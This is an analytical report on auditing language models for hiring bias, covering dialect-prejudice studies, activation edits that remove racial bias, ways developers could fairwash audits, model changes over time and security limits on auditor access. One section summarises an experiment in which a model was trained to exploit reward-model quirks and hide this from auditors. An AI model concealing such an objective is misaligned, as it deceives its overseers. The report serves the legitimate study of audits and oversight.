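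A dangerous-capability audit looks for the worst thing a model can do. Gradients help auditors construct inputs that make a model fail, including apparent gibberish that a person would be unlikely to try. Fine-tuning, further training that can undo a model's refusals, can show which harmful abilities remain. Queries are a poor substitute for either. If a model gives 10,000 harmless answers in a row, the auditor can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 answers to similar prompts would be harmful. That might be far too little reassurance about weapons. In hiring, a failure that affects 3 in 10,000 applicants would be unfair to those three but would hardly change the gap between men and women.

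Casper and colleagues say a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning. They add that language models' explanations of their own decisions tend not to match how the models reached those decisions. They also say training details can point to likely problems, for instance if the people who rated a model's answers were an unrepresentative group.

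The claim about biased reasoning is the most important one for an honest developer. If the bias never changes a decision about any realistic applicant, it is hard to say whom it harms. If it changes decisions only for applicants the auditor did not think to test, the auditor needs better test cases, and internal access is one possible way to find them.

Internal access can also provide evidence that a model lacks a particular bias. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to conservative or liberal users. If nobody could work out a user's politics from the model's internal representations, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any set of answers that showed none. The same test could in principle show that a résumé screener does not use applicants' sex. It would rarely do so with ordinary résumés, because names, pronouns and colleges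 all reveal it.

### Dialect prejudice and token probabilities

Some biases barely show in an ordinary conversation with a model. The best-known example comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They gave language models short texts in African American English and in standard American English ("I be so happy" against "I am so happy") and never mentioned race. They then asked the models to complete a sentence about what a person who says this tends to be, and read off the probability of adjectives such as "lazy" or "intelligent". For texts with matched meanings, the score for an adjective x was

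q(x) = (1/n) × Σ log( p(x | African American English textᵢ) / p(x | standard English textᵢ) )

A positive score means that the model links the adjective more strongly with African American English. The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, the newest being GPT-4. When they asked GPT-4 openly about African Americans, its five strongest associations were all positive, including "intelligent" and "ambitious". When the prompts differed only in dialect, the top five were all negative: "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Training with human feedback had improved the answers to open questions but had no clear effect on the associations with dialect.

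An auditor without token probabilities could still estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly, but unlikely words require many repetitions. Suppose a model completes the sentence with "lazy" 0.1% of the time after one text and 0.05% after the other. By the same margin formula, the auditor would need about 23,000 answers to each text before the difference exceeded the margin of error. With token probabilities, one query per text is enough. But even in 2024, GPT-4's interface did not give probabilities for all the adjectives, so Hofmann and colleagues left the model out of their comparison with older human stereotypes.

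Their other experiments are closer to what an audit would measure. In imaginary trials where a short text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the defendants had committed murder, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. The researchers derived these verdicts from token probabilities, but an auditor could run a similar test by making the model choose an answer. Varying the dialect was the important step, and anyone with black-box access can do that.

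*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) repeated the adjective test on ten newer open-weight models, this time about housing, and added two kinds of Nigerian English. The models again linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English. When judging possible tenants, they were about 20% more likely to attach a negative adjective to a speaker of Nigerian Pidgin. Abdullah and Orji say audits that look only at generated text would miss this.

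They also acknowledge that the effects are small. For comparison, they tested a trivial difference, whether a person likes red or blue, and the dialect effects were only modestly larger. Some opposites rose together: Nigerian Pidgin made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely, which is hard to read as a stereotype. The experiment also measured probabilities rather than decisions, and a 20% rise in the probability of an unlikely adjective may never change a decision from "yes" to "no". A sensible auditor would probably treat such a result as a lead, then submit the same cover letter in two dialects and compare the approval rates.

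The format of an auditor's questions can also affect how much bias the audit finds. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C., 2026) found that models showed more dialect bias when they judged two tweets together than when they judged each alone. Further training to reduce the bias helped with some traits when the tweets appeared separately, but the improvement did not hold consistently in direct comparisons. A recruiter who asks a model to choose between two candidates is asking for a direct comparison, so an auditor should test that format too.

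### Hiring bias that returns in realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, give perhaps the clearest case of a bias that a simple audit misses and a better one finds. They asked models to screen résumés that differed only in signals of race or sex, and instructed them not to discriminate. With minimal prompts, they found almost no differences in how the models treated the résumés. The bias appeared when they added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

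The bias returned, with interview rates differing by up to 12%, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Adding details about Meta to the prompt increased the gap in one open model, Mistral Small, from 2% to 11%. The same details produced racial gaps of 6% to 9% in three closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those gaps disappeared when the models had to reason in writing before deciding, but returned when the prompt also required a candidate in the top 10%.

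Karvonen and Marks found this with black-box access. The earlier audits went wrong because their prompts were too simple, so access to the weights would not necessarily have fixed them. Reading the models' written reasoning did not help. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or sex. This supports Casper and colleagues on self-explanations, but the auditor could still detect the bias by counting decisions.

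White-box access became useful when Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the bias. They ran texts that signalled different races through a model and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gave a direction, u, along which the model's activations varied with race. They also calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. While the model processed a résumé, they changed each activation v to

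v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) × u

where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along the direction u. After the change, every résumé sits at the same midpoint on the race direction, and the rest of the activation stays as it was. They did the same for sex, at every layer of the model.

The edit brought the gaps below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Karvonen and Marks could try it on only four open models, because it requires changing activations, which the closed models' interfaces did not allow. They usually left detailed job descriptions out of their prompts, and they compared only Black with White candidates and men with women.

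The edit also helped to explain a bias. Models favoured candidates who belonged to alumni groups from historically Black colleges, but a college can signal prestige or region as well as race. Karvonen and Marks had found their race direction in separate texts unrelated to colleges, and neutralising it greatly reduced the preference. This is reasonably good evidence that the models were responding to race. A black-box auditor could test many more pairs of colleges but would have trouble ruling out every other difference between them.

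### Small groups and a limited number of queries

Averages are least reliable for small groups. Suppose the auditor has 10,000 résumés from the majority and only 60 from disabled applicants, and the approval rates are again 30% and 25%. The margin of error on the difference is about 11 points, almost all of it because the second group is so small. Testing more majority applicants would not help, and access to the model's weights would not supply more résumés from disabled applicants. The auditor can write artificial résumés, but must then guess what realistic ones look like.

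Auditing combinations of traits is harder. Ten yes-or-no traits give 1,024 combinations, or nearly 60,000 groups if the auditor can also leave any trait unspecified. Testing each of the 1,024 combinations at the usual 5% false-positive rate would produce about 50 false alarms even if the model were fair. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier work showing that auditing fairness across subgroups is computationally hard. Internal access might help auditors choose which groups to test first, but none of these studies tested whether auditors find neglected groups faster with it than with queries.

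Choosing queries more carefully can help, and it needs only black-box access. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) first query a small, balanced set of examples. They then train two small stand-in models that roughly reproduce the answers so far, one with the largest possible fairness gap and the other with the smallest. The true gap should lie between these two. They next query the examples on which the stand-ins disagree most, and repeat the process until the range is narrow enough.

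The measure of bias was the gap between two groups in how reliably the model ranks true cases above false ones. On a hate-speech classifier with a large, deliberately planted bias, the method needed 144 queries to get within 0.02 of the true gap, while ordinary sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956. On GPT-4.1-mini, which predicted people's occupations from short biographies of men and women, the method needed 340 queries and balanced sampling needed 1,748. With a looser target of 0.05, the reduction on GPT-4.1-mini was much smaller (148 queries against 212).

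An accuracy of 0.02 isn't very precise for GPT-4.1-mini, whose actual gaps were only about 0.02 to 0.045. The stand-ins were also a poor match for such a large model, so Hartmann and colleagues warn that the calculated range is a practical guide and not a guarantee. The method reduces the number of queries, but the auditor still needs a pool of examples with known groups and correct answers. For hiring, that would mean knowing who would have been good at the job. Repeatedly training the stand-ins also takes considerable computing power, which is a drawback for a method meant to help auditors with small budgets.

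### Tracing a bias to the training data

Even a perfect measurement of a gap does not show what caused it. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that models pick up dialect prejudice from web text, which includes mocking imitations of African American English. Developers filter out a lot of open racism, but at the time nothing in the usual training process targeted covert racism. This explanation is plausible, but Hofmann and colleagues did not test it by training a model on different data.

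Later work identifies more specific possible causes. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research which found that filters on training data disproportionately remove African American English, leaving it in as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. It also cites a study which found that reward models, used to score a language model's answers during training, often rated texts in this dialect lower. To check for either problem, an auditor has to examine the data, the filters and the reward model rather than query the finished model. That requires outside-the-box access if the developer keeps these private.

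Token probabilities can hint at why a model is biased. Abdullah and Orji used them to measure perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text. Perplexity was 243 for African American English, 195 for Nigerian Pidgin and 71 for standard American English, and it had a correlation of 0.92 with how negative the models' associations were. That fits the idea that models know too little about some dialects, but the correlation is based on only four varieties of English, so it is weak evidence about causes.

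Even full access to the training data might not show what causes a bias. An auditor might find that the data contains few texts by some group, but this is only a possible cause. To confirm it, the auditor would have to change the data and retrain, which is far too expensive for an ordinary audit of a frontier model.

### What detecting, explaining and repairing require

| What the auditor wants to know | Access it usually takes | What else it takes |
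|---|---|---|
| Does the model approve one group less often? | Black-box | Representative résumés and each applicant's group |
| Does a name, college or dialect change the decision? | Black-box | Matched pairs and realistic prompts |
| Does it change the model's probabilities but not its decision? | Grey-box, or black-box with thousands of repeated queries | A follow-up test on decisions |
| Which internal feature produces the gap? | White-box | An experiment that changes the feature |
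| Did the training data or process cause it? | Outside-the-box | Ideally, a second model trained differently |
| Has a repair worked? | Black-box | New test cases that the developer has not seen |

The first premise of the argument, that a credible fairness audit needs deep access, is therefore too broad. If the developer is honest, auditors can usually detect a gap in decisions without deep access, though they usually need it to explain the gap. Most of the detection failures here came from unrealistic prompts, missing group labels or too few people in a group, and access to the weights would not have fixed any of these problems.

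Repairing a bias often requires white-box access, but the developer already has it. The auditor can report the gap, leave the developer to edit or retrain the model, and then test it again from outside. This works less well if the developer denies there is a problem or says the gap has an innocent explanation. The auditor may then need to look inside the model to respond. It could reasonably ask for access to investigate that gap, instead of a copy of everything at the start.

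## Whether the model audited is the model in use

An auditor who can only send queries has to trust the developer to pass them to the model that customers use. If the developer uses a different system to answer auditors, or changes the model after the audit, even a precise measurement may describe a system that nobody is using. This is probably the best argument for the first premise, that a credible audit needs deep access, because an auditor can tell little from answers alone about which system produced them.

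Fairwashing means making an unfair system look fair to an auditor. A developer can do this by altering answers, choosing which records the auditor sees, or giving a misleading explanation of the model. Models also change for ordinary commercial reasons, which can make an audit wrong without anyone meaning to deceive.

### Altering a few answers

To alter the answers, the developer first has to recognise the auditor's queries. That is often easy, because regulators usually have to announce an audit in advance, according to Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*. The developer then changes just enough answers to pass. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate the minimum:

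answers to change ≥ (true gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group

In the hiring case, the model approved 120 of 400 men (30%) and 63 of 300 women (21%), a gap of 9 percentage points. If the auditor tolerates a gap of 3 points, the developer must change (0.09 − 0.03) × 300 = 18 of the 700 test answers to pass, turning rejections of women into approvals. This raises the women's approval rate in the test to 27% but does nothing for real applicants.

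Meta has reportedly done something similar outside hiring. Japanese regulators searched Meta's public library of the advertisements on its platforms to look for scams. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the regulators' search terms, ran the same searches and deleted the ads that came up, instead of filtering scams systematically.

A developer could also answer honestly during the audit and switch models later. If it expects the auditor to repeat the old queries, the new model must give the same answers to those, but it can treat everyone else differently. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, work out how much worse the gap could get:

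increase in the gap ≥ (N − B) / size of the larger group

Here B is the number of people the auditor tested, and N is the number whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap. In the hiring case, N is 343, the sum of 280 rejected men and 63 approved women. Even if the auditor picks the best 100 people to test, the gap could grow by 243/400, or about 61 percentage points. This assumes the company wants to be as unfair as possible and can build a model with any pattern of answers. In experiments with ordinary classifiers, the gap grew by less than the formula allows, and larger audits reduced the growth without eliminating it.

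### Choosing a flattering sample

An auditor who works from past decisions can also be misled if the company selects the records. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) shows how a company could make its decisions look fair by publishing a biased sample of real, unaltered ones.

The company first picks an approval rate that both groups should appear to have, then draws approved and rejected people from each group in the proportions that produce it. If the company chooses these people carelessly, the sample looks odd, perhaps because the women in it earn far more than women generally do. The company therefore chooses the records that keep the sample as close as possible to the full dataset. Fukuchi and colleagues measured closeness by Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move the records in one dataset to turn it into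 the other.

One test of this method used 1,000 invented loan applicants with a true gap of 20 points. The company published 200 of the decisions, and the gap in these was below 10 points. With the best choice of approval rate, statistical tests flagged the sample about 5% of the time, as often as they would flag an honest one. The method also worked on the COMPAS reoffending data and on census records.

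The checker had a separate sample of the population but not the company's decisions about the people in it, which would have been enough to calculate the gap. So the auditor should choose which records to examine. A private auditor who accepts whatever file the employer sends can be deceived this way, and inspecting the model's weights would not show which records the employer had left out. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies other ways to doctor an audit dataset and statistical tests for detecting them.

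### Explaining an unfair model with fair rules

Companies sometimes explain a complicated model with a simple one that imitates it, such as a short list of rules. Close agreement between the two is weak evidence that the explanation is honest, because the rules can match the model on nearly every case and still look fairer than the model. *Fairwashing* (2019) introduced LaundryML, an algorithm that searches for such rules. In the hiring case, rules that agreed with the model on 682 of the 700 applicants could show a gap of 3 points instead of 9. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) found that agreement can stay high even for people whose cases the company did not use to build the explanation.

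Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, asked when an auditor can detect this. They proved that an imperfect explanation of an unfair model can understate the gap even if its mistakes affect both groups equally. In that case

understatement = true gap × (1 + F − T)

where T is the share of the model's approvals that the rules also approve, and F is the share of its rejections that the rules wrongly approve. If T is 95% and F is 5%, the rules hide a tenth of the gap, so 9 points become 8.1. An auditor therefore cannot treat every understatement as fraud.

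Deliberate fairwashing tends to leave a different pattern, because the rules have to err in opposite directions for the two groups. They might approve women whom the model rejected and reject men whom it approved. Shamsabadi and colleagues built a detector that compares the errors between groups. When a simulated company that knew about the detector tried to evade it, the explanation still showed a gap of more than 10 points between the groups, so it failed to make the model look fair.

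The proof covers yes-or-no decisions, two groups and the demographic parity gap. The detector needs the model's real decisions but not its weights. The researchers imagine these decisions coming from users who complained. An auditor with enough of them could measure the gap without any explanation from the company.

### How flexible models make cheating easier

Some models are easier to audit than others. A simple scoring formula with a few inputs can't change its answer about one applicant without changing its answers about similar ones, so the auditor learns something from each query about applicants who were not tested. A model that can memorise any pattern of answers can change one answer without changing the others. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that, for such models, no strategy for choosing queries protects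 against a later switch of model better than random sampling does.

They measured how widely the parity gap could vary among all the models that fit the answers the auditor has seen. Counting direction, the gap runs from −1 to 1, so the range is 2 wide before the audit. Afterwards it is

2 − (share of group 1 tested + share of group 0 tested)

Testing a tenth of each group leaves a range of 1.8, so the audit rules out very little about a company that is willing to switch models afterwards. The company must answer honestly during the audit and keep those answers the same later, but it can change everything else. In experiments on three datasets with linear models, small neural networks and decision trees, more flexible models were generally easier to manipulate. The experiments did not include language models, though a frontier model is surely flexible enough to be among the easiest to manipulate.

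Godinot and colleagues hope their result will persuade lawmakers to give regulators more than black-box access. The result shows that cleverer queries won't solve the problem, but seeing the weights might not solve it either, since a company could still switch models after the inspection.

### What the auditor already knows

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suppose that an auditor has a dataset labelled with correct decisions. A company that changes answers to look fair will contradict some of these labels, and the auditor flags the company if its answers contain more errors than a good model would make.

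The labels have to be kept secret from the company. If it knows which answers the auditor would find plausible, it can choose a set that is both plausible and fair. This holds as long as an honest company's answers would look plausible and so would at least one fair set of answers.

Secret labels made gaps harder to hide, but did not always stop companies from hiding them. In tests on census records and photographs of celebrities, companies could typically hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. When the task was to tell whether a celebrity was smiling, the gap they could hide fell to zero as the auditor used more labelled examples, up to 5,000. In the other tests, companies could still hide part of the gap. Good models give nearly the same answers about smiles, so the auditor can be strict about mistakes. On harder tasks, even an honest company's model makes many mistakes, so the auditor has to allow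 more of them.

This is discouraging for hiring, where there is rarely a correct answer to compare with. The best comparison would be the answers the same model gives to ordinary customers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call this ideal but unrealistic for most platforms. It is more realistic for a frontier model whose developer sells access to the public.

### What happened to four models in a year

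*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on ordinary change. Facchini ran the same audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. Language models, acting as venture capital investors, read a startup pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. Founders differed only in university and in name, which signalled sex and origin. Each run took 5,400 queries, and the study made 248,400 calls to models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic over 13 months.

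Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. Both rounds used byte-identical prompts and a model name that included the release date, which is supposed to specify one version. But the overall pattern of bias had changed significantly. GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities about €17,000 more on average than other founders in 2025, and about €13,000 more in 2026. An advantage of 0.30 standard deviations for French names over White American ones had disappeared. A repeat five weeks later found no further detectable change.

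The evidence is stronger for the overall pattern than for any single effect. When Facchini treated the 36 founder names as the units of analysis and corrected for testing nine effects, no individual change was significant. The 2025 responses also do not show which model produced them, so its identity has to be inferred from the code used to send the queries. The preference for female founders barely changed, so an audit of sex alone would have remained reasonably accurate.

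The newer models also showed the preference for elite universities, but not always in the same form. It appeared in all 16 runs of the original pitch. In October, it was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 pairings of six models with six pitches, and the three exceptions all involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini does not call the preference unfair, since education is not a protected trait and might be relevant to an investor.

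DeepSeek's models show how an old audit could mislead. Among founders who received money, the advantage of an elite university shrank from about €30,000 with the 2025 model to €9,000 with its successor, but the gap in the chance of getting any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement. Only OpenAI's old and new models were run on the same day. For DeepSeek, Google and Mistral, the runs were a year apart, so changes other than the model may have affected the results.

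Facchini also compared the notice that companies promise before withdrawing a model with what they gave:

| Company | Notice stated in its documentation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models | Three months for GPT-4.1, due to shut down in January 2027 |
| Mistral | Six months for generally available models | Three months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Google | None for stable versions | About three and a half months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
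| Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek's models | Two to three weeks | Withdrew DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service used in the study |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 was still available |

None of these periods covers the full year for which a New York City bias audit is valid. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. The public contracts guaranteed neither a stable model nor a fixed notice period before changes, although large customers may negotiate better terms.

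An employer could be using a different system from the one it audited, even if nobody lied to it, because some changes are hard to notice. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash and announced this in a changelog, but not in the model's responses. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year in ways that can affect a model's output, but it does not give dates.

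### Finding an objective that a model conceals

A model may also have a trait that ordinary queries don't reveal. For a 2025 paper, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit supposed quirks in the system that scored its answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it not to admit this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. The three teams with the weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only send queries, did not.

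This is good evidence that deeper access helps when auditors don't know what they are looking for. But only four teams took part, and because the fourth had neither the weights nor the data, the result does not show which mattered more.

The experiment is only partly relevant to bias. Someone checking for a gap between men and women already knows what to count, and the gap will show in the model's decisions for as long as it persists. The experiment is more relevant to a bias with an unexpected trigger. Suppose a model rejected anyone whose résumé mentioned a lawsuit against a former employer. An auditor might never think to test for that, but could perhaps find it in the training data. The experiment also does not address the problem of swapped models, because every team investigated the right model.

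### Would the weights settle it?

Suppose the developer in the hiring case gives in and hands over a copy of the weights. The auditor can then run any number of tests in private, so the developer can't recognise the queries and alter the answers. This advantage is consistent with Goyal and colleagues' finding that internal values help to expose swapped answers.

But the developer could hand over the weights of a fairer model than the one in use. Even the right weights are only part of the product, which usually also includes standing instructions, filters and the vendor's own software. Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights, according to the documents that Facchini collected. An auditor who had only the weights would not have seen the change. The auditor's copy also goes out of date as soon as the developer releases an update.

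The auditor needs evidence that the system being tested is the one that decides about real applicants. Black-box queries are then usually enough to measure a gap between groups. A copy of the weights doesn't replace this evidence, because the weights could belong to a different model. The risk that a developer is dishonest is therefore a stronger reason to verify which model is in use than to give the auditor a copy. The first premise still holds in a weaker form, because verification may itself require some access to the developer's servers.

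### Tying the audit to the product

**Undercover queries** are the simplest check. The auditor opens an ordinary customer account, submits some of the same résumés and compares the answers with those from the official audit. If the developer changed a share *s* of its official answers at random and cannot recognise the *k* cases being checked, the chance of catching at least one change is

1 − (1 − s)^k

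In the hiring case, the developer changed 18 of 700 answers, so *s* is about 2.6%. Checking 20 résumés would expose the changes about 41% of the time, and checking 100 would expose them about 93% of the time. A language model may answer the same question differently on different days, so the auditor would need repeated answers before accusing anyone. An auditor who can send enough undercover queries could also skip the official channel and measure the gap directly.

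The developer may notice an audit run through a customer account, because hundreds of résumés that differ only in the name look like a test. It could then treat that account specially or close it. A customer account also gives access only to the developer's general model, not to the version that the employer's vendor has set up with its own instructions. To test that version, the auditor needs the employer's cooperation or has to send test applications through the employer's website.

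**Surprise re-audits** deal with change over time. Facchini recommends repeating an audit when the model changes instead of at a fixed interval. This works for announced retirements but not for unannounced changes, so some re-audits should probably happen at random times. Reusing test cases makes it easier to tell a change in the model from a change in the test, but it also makes the audit easier to recognise. Mixing old cases with new ones is a reasonable compromise.

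**Version records** would attach to every answer the name of the model that produced it and a fingerprint of the system. They are inexpensive, and an honest employer could use them to see when its audit no longer applies. However, the developer writes the record, so a dishonest developer could falsify it. Even an accurate record can miss a change in the model's behavior. Claude Fable 5.1's measured preference for elite founders rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks while the recorded model name stayed the same. Facchini could not tell whether this was a real change or normal variation between runs.

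**Cryptographic commitments** make it harder for a developer to misrepresent later which model was audited. The developer runs the file of weights through a function that turns it into a short string, and gives the auditor the string. Changing a single weight changes the string, and finding a different file that produces the same string is practically impossible. The auditor learns nothing useful about the weights, but can later check whether a file is the one the developer committed to. The developer should also commit to the instructions and filters, because otherwise it could change them without the auditor being able to tell.

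A developer can also commit to answers. In the protocol of Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, the developer and auditor agree on a large pool of test cases, and the developer records its answers to all of them and commits to the full list. The auditor then looks up a random selection using private information retrieval, which hides from the developer which answers the auditor has read. Each lookup takes about 0.12 seconds in a one-gigabyte database.

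A cheating developer now has to alter answers across the whole pool, including extra ones in case the auditor's sample is unfavorable. The auditor still needs some cases with known answers, perhaps from undercover queries, to detect the changes. By the researchers' calculations, the protocol often roughly doubled the chance of detection, but that chance remained very small on a hate-speech dataset where one group made up only 8% of the cases. The calculations also assume that the developer wants an 80% chance of passing, and one willing to take more risk could alter fewer answers. The protocol also doesn't prevent the developer from answering the entire pool with a fairer model.

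Commitments to weights have a similar weakness. They fix a file but do not show that the file produced a particular answer, so a developer could commit to one model and serve another. Ruling this out requires either attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about which program is running, or a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model gave the answer.

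## Which security controls keep outsiders away from frontier models

Checking which model is in use requires some access to the developer's servers, and frontier developers have been restricting several kinds of access. Some of these restrictions hinder a bias auditor much more than others. The auditor in the hiring case usually doesn't need the weights to test whether the model approves fewer women, but can do nothing without an account.

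### Guarding the weights

In their 2024 report for RAND, Nevo and colleagues concentrated on model weights partly because stealing them spares a thief the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4. They put the cost of running a model at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, so $1,000 would buy someone with stolen weights at least 200 million tokens. Weights are also easier to guard than most of a developer's other secrets, because copying the terabytes in a frontier model is fairly noticeable, whereas an engineer can remember the model's design.

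RAND lists 38 ways to attack the weights and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attackers |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

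*Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes SL5 as the security level for a developer that is a state's priority target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn that level into requirements for data centres. It assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving its own "ASL-3" protections, but not to any of these levels. The policy recommends security close to SL4 for the whole industry once models can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, but Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow that recommendation if its competitors do not.

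Anthropic's policy updates page (2026) includes its 2024 plans for ASL-3, under which no employee would have permanent access to the model weights. Anyone who needed access would have to give a reason, get a colleague's approval and confirm the request with a hardware device, and the access would be temporary. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 covers, whereas RAND's similarly named SL3 includes insider threats. An auditor with a login would be a kind of insider, so Anthropic has a decent reason to keep auditors away from the weights.

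OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, does not name a RAND level either. OpenAI says it encrypts the weights of unreleased models, requires more than one person to approve access and keeps detailed logs. Only authorised staff can use interfaces to the weights, and the company monitors and rate-limits these interfaces.

OpenAI's controls become stricter as its models become more dangerous. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached this threshold for cyberattacks. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced stronger encryption and weight protection, and a pause in any internal work on Astra that did not meet the new rules. Its *Pacing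 model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that much of that work was still on hold eleven days later, and that safety and alignment research would move to the new environments first. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the threshold. Since OpenAI's own researchers had to wait, an outsider who wanted to study hiring bias inside the model would be unlikely to get access quickly.

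Google DeepMind has used RAND's levels more directly. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 recommended security at about SL2 for models that could substantially help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders, but it does not set a level of security. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and the hardware they run on. Providers can show compliance by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice, which requires them to state which attackers they intend to stop, encrypt stored weights, and regularly review who has access to them. OpenAI designed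 its governance framework to meet both SB 53 and the code.

Neither set of rules forbids a developer from authorising an auditor. A developer may still judge an auditor's laptop or office too insecure, but these laws don't require it to.

Locking up the weights prevents an auditor from testing a copy in private. Unless the developer provides another way, the auditor also can't compute gradients, fine-tune the model or make the edits to activations that Karvonen and Marks used to remove racial bias. The developer could often provide one, since most uses of a model do not require free access to read the full weights, as Nevo and colleagues point out. They recommend copy-resistant interfaces, which let people use the weights without being able to copy them. An auditor could in principle use such an interface to average a model's activations for men's and women's résumés.

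Developers justify these controls on security grounds, and for weights the justification is convincing. Even a developer with no competitors would have good reason to restrict access to a model that can find and exploit flaws in well-defended systems, though the same controls also protect an expensive asset from competitors.

### Models that outsiders cannot query

Even a black-box audit requires the ability to query the model. In the summer of 2026, the US government intervened twice to restrict or delay access to frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Fears about cyberattacks prompted both interventions.

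The government then made these reviews more formal. President Trump had ordered officials in June to write a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, and the White House presented it to a small group of companies in August. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together the main terms from sources and other press reports:

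- A developer can give the government a closed model for up to 30 days before release, and should submit a version that is nearly ready to launch.
- The framework covers state-of-the-art models that present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail. Even the developer's own employees would reportedly have limited access.
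- Unnamed "trusted partners" get early access to the most powerful models.
- Open-weight models appear to be exempt.

Officials told the companies that they would not publish the text. Semafor reported industry concern that firms left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew little about. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act (Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

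As long as the text is secret, a bias auditor cannot find out whether the review covers discrimination or how to apply to become a trusted partner. The review probably does not cover discrimination, since everything reported about the framework concerns national security.

The 30 days are not a serious loss for the auditor. Employers cannot use an unreleased model to reject anyone either, so an audit that starts on release day would miss few decisions. The audit could not influence the launch, but the developer could still correct the model afterwards.

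A model that stays restricted to vetted customers is a bigger problem for outside auditors. A customer might use it to screen job applicants, but an auditor could not send it résumés directly. The auditor would have to work through the employer's account, which requires the employer's cooperation and makes undercover queries nearly impossible. But a model with few customers probably affects fewer applicants than one anybody can use.

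Developers already make exceptions for some outsiders. OpenAI said in August that government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" would test Astra, and that it would recommend security controls to outside testers for the riskier work. Anthropic currently exempts trusted users from some of its misuse filters. In its 2024 plans, it said it would judge applicants for these exemptions by their trustworthiness and the benefits of their intended use. A professional bias auditor should be able to show that the work is beneficial, and a background check could help establish trustworthiness. Sorting résumés also doesn't require turning off any filter against weapons or hacking, so a bias auditor would be asking for less than many safety testers do.

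### Token probabilities and hidden reasoning

Paying customers also see less of what a model computes than auditors would like. In 2025, Anthropic's public programming interface did not provide token probabilities. OpenAI's provided them for at most the 20 likeliest tokens at each position, and its early reasoning models did not provide any. (Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer.)

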